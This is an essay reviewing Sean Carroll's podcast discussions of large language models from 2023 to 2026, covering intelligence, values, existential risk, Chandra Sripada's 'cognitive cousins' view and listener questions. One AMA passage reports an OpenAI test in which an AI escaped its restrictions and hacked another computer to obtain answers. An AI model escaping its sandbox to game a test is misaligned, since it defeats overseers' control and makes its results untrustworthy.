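One listener replied that evolution didn't put goals into humans one by one either. Those goals emerged because they helped people survive and reproduce, and training could produce goals in an LLM in a similar way. A chatbot might, for example, acquire the goal of sounding smart because people reward answers that sound smart. This is a good objection because it shows that something could have goals without ever being hungry or bored, though it doesn't challenge Carroll's point about feelings.

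Carroll objected to calling LLMs "intelligent." People know roughly what the word means when they apply it to each other, but he argued that applying it to an LLM leads them to assume it has the other traits they expect of an intelligent person, such as wanting things. He compared this with "entanglement" in quantum mechanics, which makes people imagine a string connecting two particles.

He objected even more to the word "values". AI researchers often discuss a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into paperclips. Carroll said the instruction is not a value, because "values are not instructions you can't help but follow". As a moral constructivist, he thinks people construct morality by working their existing feelings and preferences into something consistent. An LLM has no such feelings to start from. He was happy for researchers to prevent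 AI from harming people, but wanted them to call this "AI safety" rather than "value alignment".

The paperclip maker would be just as dangerous if nobody called its objective a value, and so would Stuart Russell's carbon dioxide machine.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument against Carroll's view of intelligence. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and the argument is that we should judge machines by the same standard. Carroll had answered this in advance by arguing that sounding intelligent is a reliable sign of intelligence in people but a much weaker one in LLMs, because they are trained to sound human. His answer works well against evidence from fluent conversation, but less well against evidence from solving new problems, where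 there is no human answer to copy.

Carroll based his last claim on how well LLMs imitate people. Ten years earlier, he said, many people would have expected a machine to need something like the brain's complicated mechanisms to talk like a person. He suggested two explanations for why it didn't. People may be simpler than they think, so that a fairly short table of inputs and outputs would describe most of what they do. Or they may be complex but run mostly on autopilot, using their full abilities only occasionally. He thought either could be true, but noted that the autopilot explanation would fit with the fact that it is hard, though possible, to catch an LLM out.

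These arguments depend on the premise that LLMs do not think as people do. By August 2026, Carroll was treating that premise as an open question in his episode description for *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026).

He also guessed in 2023 that LLMs might not become good at the insights needed for cutting-edge research on any reasonable timescale, though he said he didn't know. That guess now looks wrong, since AI is producing important new results in mathematics.

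Christopher Kavanagh, an anthropologist, and Matthew Browne, a psychologist, reviewed the episode at length in March 2024 on their podcast *Decoding the Gurus*, which examines public intellectuals. They jokingly titled the review "Sean Carroll: The Worst Guru Yet?!?", but according to a comment on Carroll's page, they praised him throughout and found almost nothing wrong.

### Existential risk

At the end of the episode, Carroll explained why he did not worry much about AI wiping out humanity. He split the argument for worrying into two parts. The first is that even a tiny chance of extinction matters enormously. The second is that there must be at least a tiny chance, because an AI with godlike intelligence would outwit anyone who tried to control it.

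He replied that AI also has a tiny chance of saving humanity from something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so a small risk does not by itself show that AI is bad on balance. He thought the phrase "godlike intelligence" repeated the mistake of treating an LLM as a person, only a smarter one. He was more concerned about misinformation, fakes, and AI that makes mistakes when judging who is ill or who deserves parole, a job or health insurance. He thought learning to regulate these problems would make the existential ones much less likely.

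His first reply works against someone who relies only on a tiny chance, but it doesn't answer people who think the chance is substantial. His evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion, because existential risk is mostly about future AI, and he had said at the start that he would talk only about the LLMs of the time and that future AI could be very different. Several listeners made this point. One agreed that LLMs were no danger but said the real problem was gradually losing control as companies and countries competed to make AI more capable. Carroll's advice to deal with present harms is sensible either way, though rules about parole decisions may not help much with a system that its makers can't control.

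### The coming transition

Carroll returned to the future of AI four months later in episode 270, *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (Carroll, 2024), released on 25 March 2024. Its broader subject was whether technology was about to change human life as thoroughly as agriculture once did. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had died a few days before the recording, had popularised the technological singularity, the idea that AI will design better AI, which will design better AI still, until progress becomes practically infinite.

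Carroll still distrusted Ray Kurzweil's version of this idea, as he had in 2019. But a lecture by Geoffrey West, one of the podcast's first guests, made him take a singularity more seriously. West showed that people are adopting new technologies faster and faster, and his argument hardly depended on AI.

The mathematics differs from Kurzweil's exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals and is still finite at any given date. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the quantity can in theory reach infinity on a particular date, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. Real quantities never get there, but physicists see curves like this when a substance changes from one state to another. West's example was the heat capacity of propane. Carroll suggested that society might be approaching a similar change, perhaps 50 to 100 years away, and would then settle into a new way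 of living. He warned that it is hard to distinguish such a curve from exponential growth, or from growth about to level off, when the data are noisy.

AI is one of three forces Carroll discussed in the two-hour episode, along with environmental damage and advances in biology such as gene editing. It takes up a little over 20 minutes. He repeated that LLMs think differently from people and was not worried about an AI dictator. But he argued that AI would speed up other research, for example by simulating drug trials, and that this could produce runaway progress even if AI never became generally intelligent. He therefore accepted much of the feedback loop that Vinge had described, while still objecting to the word "intelligence".

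Carroll also wondered whether AI could replace him as an author. He searched Amazon for AI-written books under his name and found none, but he did find summaries of his real books that were clearly written by AI. He said a model could already write a new Sean Carroll book, but it would be bad because LLMs predict what comes next and a good book is often unpredictable. One way around this would be to generate a thousand books and keep the best, but that would take a lot of energy, and someone would still have to pick out the good one.

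Carroll thought the effect on public trust was a bigger problem. AI makes it easier to fake evidence and to dismiss real evidence as fake. He gave the example of Donald Trump, who had already claimed that recordings of him were AI-generated.

Carroll described a bad long-term outcome and a good one. In the bad one, technology gets better at extracting money, data and effort from people, without anyone intending harm. He compared this to *The Matrix*, in which machines use human bodies as batteries. Companies already charge more for a taxi when demand is high, and AI could help them work out the most each customer will put up with. In the good outcome, machines do the dull work and people share the gains, perhaps through a four-day week or a basic income. Carroll said he was "not optimistic about the optimistic scenario", because humanity has never faced a choice on this scale and people don't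 always choose wisely.

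## Later guests, listeners' questions and Carroll's change of mind

After "AI Thinks Different", Carroll interviewed guests who shared his doubts about LLMs and, eventually, one who made him less sure of those doubts. In *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (Carroll, 2024), released on 24 June 2024, he asked whether ChatGPT or a three-year-old is more intelligent. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that knowing more than a three-year-old isn't the same as being intelligent, and that LLMs would never be intelligent in the usual sense, though other kinds of AI might be. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which he had already discussed on Lex Fridman's podcast in the episode *François Chollet*, proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how many it already has. Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus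 (ARC) for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Six months after Carroll's episode, OpenAI's o3, a language model with extra training in reasoning, solved most of the original puzzles. Either the puzzles were a poorer test of intelligence than Chollet had hoped, or LLMs could become more intelligent than he expected.

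Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, came on the show on 17 March 2025 for the episode *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*. Carroll suggested that children might think differently from adults, not just less well, and she agreed. Adults mostly "exploit", making small improvements to what already works, while children "explore" by trying all sorts of things. In her studies, adults were better at finding the answer when it was obvious, but four-year-olds beat university students when it was unlikely. She said LLMs don't experiment in either way and only pick out patterns in what other people have already worked out.

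Gopnik also told Carroll that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people, because different mental abilities trade off against each other. She compared AI companies to the travellers in a folk tale who promise to make soup from a stone, then persuade the villagers to add an onion, a carrot and a chicken. The stone is the algorithm, and the public supplies the text, the ratings and the clever prompts. The story is a good argument against giving the algorithm all the credit, but it is less informative about what LLMs can do, since a model that depends on public contributions can still be capable.

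### Carroll's question for Chandra Sripada

Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, was the guest on 10 August 2026. Carroll opened the episode by saying that LLMs more or less pass the Turing test, in which a computer counts as thinking if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He considered most objections to this claim nitpicking. But he put himself among the "goalpost movers", who say that passing the test doesn't show that a machine thinks the way people do.

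He thought training might have led LLMs either to rediscover human ways of thinking or to find another route to the same answers, "a kind of alien intelligence". He had leaned towards the alien route because LLMs made mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Leaders of the AI industry disagreed, but he still didn't regard them as experts on thinking. Sripada did have that expertise, having spent about 20 years studying how habits and deliberate thought compete in the human mind.

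Sripada called LLMs our "cognitive cousins". He mainly argues that prediction is an extremely rich training signal, because every word of a text shows how wrong the model's last guess was. He thinks many features of human thought, which he once assumed evolution had built in, also come from learning to predict. People do predict words. In an experiment published in 1980, Kutas and Hillyard gave people sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", and the electrical activity of their brains changed within a few hundred milliseconds of the wrong word.

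He attributed the "strawberry" mistake to tokens. An LLM receives text as tokens, its equivalent of sight and hearing, so it doesn't normally deal with single letters. The mistake therefore shows how the model takes in text but very little about how it thinks. This seems right, and it removes one of Carroll's main pieces of evidence.

Carroll gave another example, in which someone who lives 500 feet from a car wash wants to get their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive. He said that an LLM would recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Tokens can't explain that answer. Sripada hadn't heard the question before and admitted that he had been about to say "walk" himself. His slip counts a little against the idea that only an alien mind would give this answer, but it doesn't explain why an LLM would.

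Carroll also pointed out that he doesn't write a book by starting with the first sentence and typing until the end, whereas an LLM produces one word at a time. Sripada replied that a model can still plan ahead. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a line of verse about seeing a carrot and having to grab it. They looked inside the model and found that it had picked "rabbit" as the rhyme for the next line before writing the words that led up to it. Models can also write out a plan and divide a task into smaller ones. Sripada said models had learned these strategies mostly from predicting text, with some help from later training.

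### The human quirks of LLMs

Much of Sripada's evidence was that LLMs share some odd human difficulties. People stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". (The horse that fell is the one that someone raced past the barn.) They also get lost when clauses sit inside other clauses, as in "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran". LLMs have trouble with both kinds of sentence.

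People remember the first and last words of a list best, and recalling one word tends to bring its neighbours to mind, especially the one that came after it. Sripada said LLMs show the same pattern with lists in their prompts. He also described a visual search task in which people look for a green L. It stands out immediately among red Ls, but when there are green Ts as well, no single feature distinguishes it and people have to check the letters one by one. This second version is also harder for models that accept images.

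Sripada argued that because psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind these effects in people, finding the same effects in LLMs suggests similar mechanisms. The inference is weaker for language than for vision. "Fell" is very unlikely after "The horse raced past the barn", so any good word predictor would give it a low probability, whatever its internal mechanism. People also avoid writing deeply nested sentences because they are hard to read, so few appear in LLMs' training data. An LLM could therefore learn to show the same difficulties as people without having the limited memory that causes them in people. The visual search result is harder to explain this way.

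A list of similarities also depends on who makes it. A sceptic could answer with a list of differences, such as the way mirror-image pulleys confused LLMs in 2025. Sripada accepted this. He told Carroll that tallying behaviour would never settle the question and that researchers had to look at the mechanisms.

### What Sripada found inside

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Sripada sees a similar division in LLMs. Some answers come almost directly from the weights, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". Others require the model to work something out from the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", a model infers that the pattern is nationality and completes the list with "French", though Carroll would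 have said "Polish". The model picks up the pattern without further training, since its weights stay fixed.

Written reasoning gives LLMs another form of slow thinking. Sripada borrowed an example from Melanie Mitchell in which Julia has two sisters and a brother, Martin, and the model is asked how many sisters Martin has. A model that responds immediately is likely to answer two, while one that reasons step by step can work out that Julia is also his sister, so he has three.

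His laboratory tested the comparison with a version of the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of a different colour and name the colour of the ink. The researchers used Gemma 2B, a small Google model trained only to predict text. They gave it the prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", to which the habitual answer is "red". Then they added a rule that swapped red and blue. Inside the model they found separate pathways for the habit and for the rule. When they trained the model to strengthen the habit, its behaviour changed as they had predicted. When they made the rule very long, the model got worse at following it, but only where the rule and the habit disagreed. People show similar patterns.

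This is the best evidence in the episode, because the researchers changed the supposed causes and saw the expected effects. But it comes from one small model in Sripada's own laboratory, and a conflict between habit and instruction might look similar in any system that has both. Carroll asked whether human thought divides into two processes or many. Sripada said that psychologists still disagree and that in LLMs the division is a continuum.

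He found another resemblance in the design of LLMs. For decades, cognitive scientists such as Allen Newell and John Anderson had modelled the mind as a "production system", a large set of if-then rules that act on a shared record of the current situation. A tea-making robot might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". If somebody drops ice into the kettle, the robot boils the water again, although nobody planned for ice.

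A transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, also keeps a running record. Each layer adds a small change to it instead of replacing it:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *f*(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*ₙ is the record after layer *n*, and *f* is what the next layer adds. Sripada interprets the additions as if-then rules that can apply to varying degrees. In the part of the network called attention, each token has a "query", which the model compares with the "keys" of earlier tokens. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's "value" the model adds to the record.

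Carroll asked whether LLMs had therefore reinvented human strategies. Sripada corrected him, explaining that engineers had built the running record into the design and the models hadn't learned it. He also explained that production systems can carry out any computation, so being able to describe a transformer as one doesn't show that it thinks like a person. Stronger evidence of a resemblance comes from his co-author, Rick Lewis, who found that transformers predict many of the same reading effects as an older production-system model.

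Lewis's group also compared what the models attend to with how long people take to read. In "The problem in the classrooms were solved", people slow down because the plural "were" makes them consider "classrooms" as the subject. A model's attention likewise spreads from "problem" to "classrooms". Other researchers have used activity inside neural networks to predict activity in people's brains. Their predictions beat chance and were usually better with larger models. Sripada said the findings were mixed but favoured his view on balance. But a model can beat chance while working very differently from a brain.

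Carroll asked why machines and people would end up thinking alike. Sripada offered an idea from Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins, which he called speculative. The idea is that the harder and more general a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so different systems are more likely to arrive at the same one.

The biggest difference he acknowledged was the amount of data. By his estimate, a child becomes fluent after hearing about 100 million tokens, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. He called this "an embarrassment for my position". He suggested that minds can acquire their contents in different ways and still end up organized similarly, and that a few engineering improvements might close the gap. The gap is still large for a theory that attributes the similarities between minds and LLMs to how they learn.

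### What changed in Carroll's view

Carroll found Sripada "very persuasive" and said the episode had "shifted my credences in important ways", though he gave no figures for these credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. He now thought it more likely that LLMs have rediscovered human methods of thinking in an important set of ways. He said he had always admitted this was possible, and that he would shift back if new evidence pointed the other way.

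So Carroll became less confident in his 2023 argument that LLMs don't think like people, but he didn't reject it completely. He also said that thinking like a person is not the same as being conscious or being a responsible moral agent. Given the evidence, this moderate change seems about right. Sripada said that he had deliberately argued one side and hadn't settled the matter.

Sripada was more willing than Carroll to draw moral conclusions. Some philosophers think a being's interests matter because it can feel, but others point to its ability to respond to reasons or pursue its own projects. Sripada argued that if LLMs resemble people in those respects, the case for giving them moral protection becomes stronger. Carroll replied with an argument from an earlier guest, Anil Seth, that consciousness may depend on living processes such as metabolism and not only on how information moves. Sripada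 said he went back and forth on this and didn't know what to think.

### Listeners' questions in 2026

Carroll answered several questions about AI in the August AMA from Mindscape (2026). He told one listener that he uses LLMs all the time, but not for difficult mathematics. For a recent paper on a cyclic universe, he had an LLM plot the solutions to his equations, which was quicker than writing the program himself and easy to check. Most of his research consists of deciding which equations to solve, and he said LLMs were no good at that. He finds them more useful for his popular books, on subjects he knows well enough to notice when "the LLM is lying to me", though he never uses them to write.

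Carroll grouped two other questions together. One listener, citing ChatGPT, said that 30 to 60 million people now used AI as a daily companion, and another asked how Carroll pictured the world in five and ten years. He did not discuss companions, and he made no forecast for either date because he doubted he had much talent for prediction. But he said that AI would matter at least as much as mobile phones and perhaps far more, which is close to what he had said in 2023.

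He was most struck by how useful AI is and how easy it is to misuse. He told a story about a Brown University professor whose students' average on take-home exams had jumped from about 70 per cent to 95. When the professor held the next exam in the classroom, several students dropped the course, and only two or three of about 50 did as well as before. Carroll has stopped setting take-home exams for the same reason.

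He also discussed a recent OpenAI test in which an AI escaped its restrictions and hacked another computer to find the answers. Carroll said OpenAI had switched off safeguards to save effort. That explains why the escape was possible, but not why the AI tried it. He concluded that AI is very dangerous, but only because of "good old natural human stupidity". He expected disasters to come from people letting AI out of the box, not from a superintelligent AI talking its way out.

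### A career in theoretical computer science

A junior academic in theoretical computer science wrote to Mindscape about his "existential dread". An OpenAI model had recently solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, and he feared that AI would soon solve the ordinary problems that kept researchers like him employed.

Carroll replied that computers would inevitably take over some of this work, as calculators had taken over multiplication. He considered mathematics the most exposed field because a computer can check a proof, whereas a theory of dark matter has to be tested by experiment. But he thought people would still have to understand the results, and he said LLMs were bad at posing profound new questions. Even if computers became better than people at all of mathematics, he said, people might keep doing it for pleasure, as they do with chess.

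His favourite comparison was with wristwatches. Cheap, accurate quartz watches put many mechanical watchmakers out of business, but the survivors made mechanical watches into luxury goods. That is encouraging for mathematics as an activity, but not for somebody who needs a salary. Sripada had been more direct about this in his interview, wondering why anyone would pay his mathematically gifted 12-year-old to be a professor when an AI that had just solved three Erdős problems was available for free.

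### Consciousness and agency

Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. A listener asked whether LLMs might have access consciousness. He cited Anthropic research on the "J-Space", a small set of internal patterns that lets a model think about a concept without writing it down.

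Carroll said no, comparing the claim to photocopying a page that says "I'm alive" and deciding that the photocopier is alive. The comparison works against a chatbot that merely says it is conscious, but the listener was asking about what happens inside the model. Carroll had not read the paper in detail, and his example was about detecting a model's emotional state, not the J-Space the listener had described. Access consciousness also concerns what a system does with information, so evidence like Sripada's bears on it more directly than on feelings. Carroll conceded that academics had done a bad job of saying in advance what would count as consciousness in a computer.

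He also denied that LLMs are agents. In his view, an agent needs some goals and the ability to think about how to achieve them, so that it tries another way when its first attempt is blocked. He counts a dog as an agent, but not a thermostat or a bacterium. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI test he had discussed earlier in the episode, in which an AI found a way around its restrictions. He could reply that the AI had no goals of its own, but then the disagreement would be about where goals have to come from, not whether LLMs can look for another way.

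Listeners kept asking about AI that autumn. In the September AMA, one asked Carroll whether he would prefer 12 human jurors or 12 AIs if he were on trial for a serious crime he hadn't committed. In the October AMA, another asked whether an AI "Sean Cairoll" might take over the podcast. A third asked whether the Sripada interview made intelligent life elsewhere seem more likely, since prediction alone might be enough for advanced thinking.

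The October list also included a question about OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. The listener asked what this meant for real fluids, which are made of atoms and so don't follow the equations at the smallest scales. He also asked what it would mean to understand something if AI produced proofs that nobody could fully follow.

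By the November AMA, Mindscape listeners were asking about OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. OpenAI had announced a proof that such a theory exists but had not released the proof. One listener asked what Carroll thought of that decision, and another was unhappy with how OpenAI had communicated the result. A third asked how he would want a company to handle a discovery in a field where he was a published expert.
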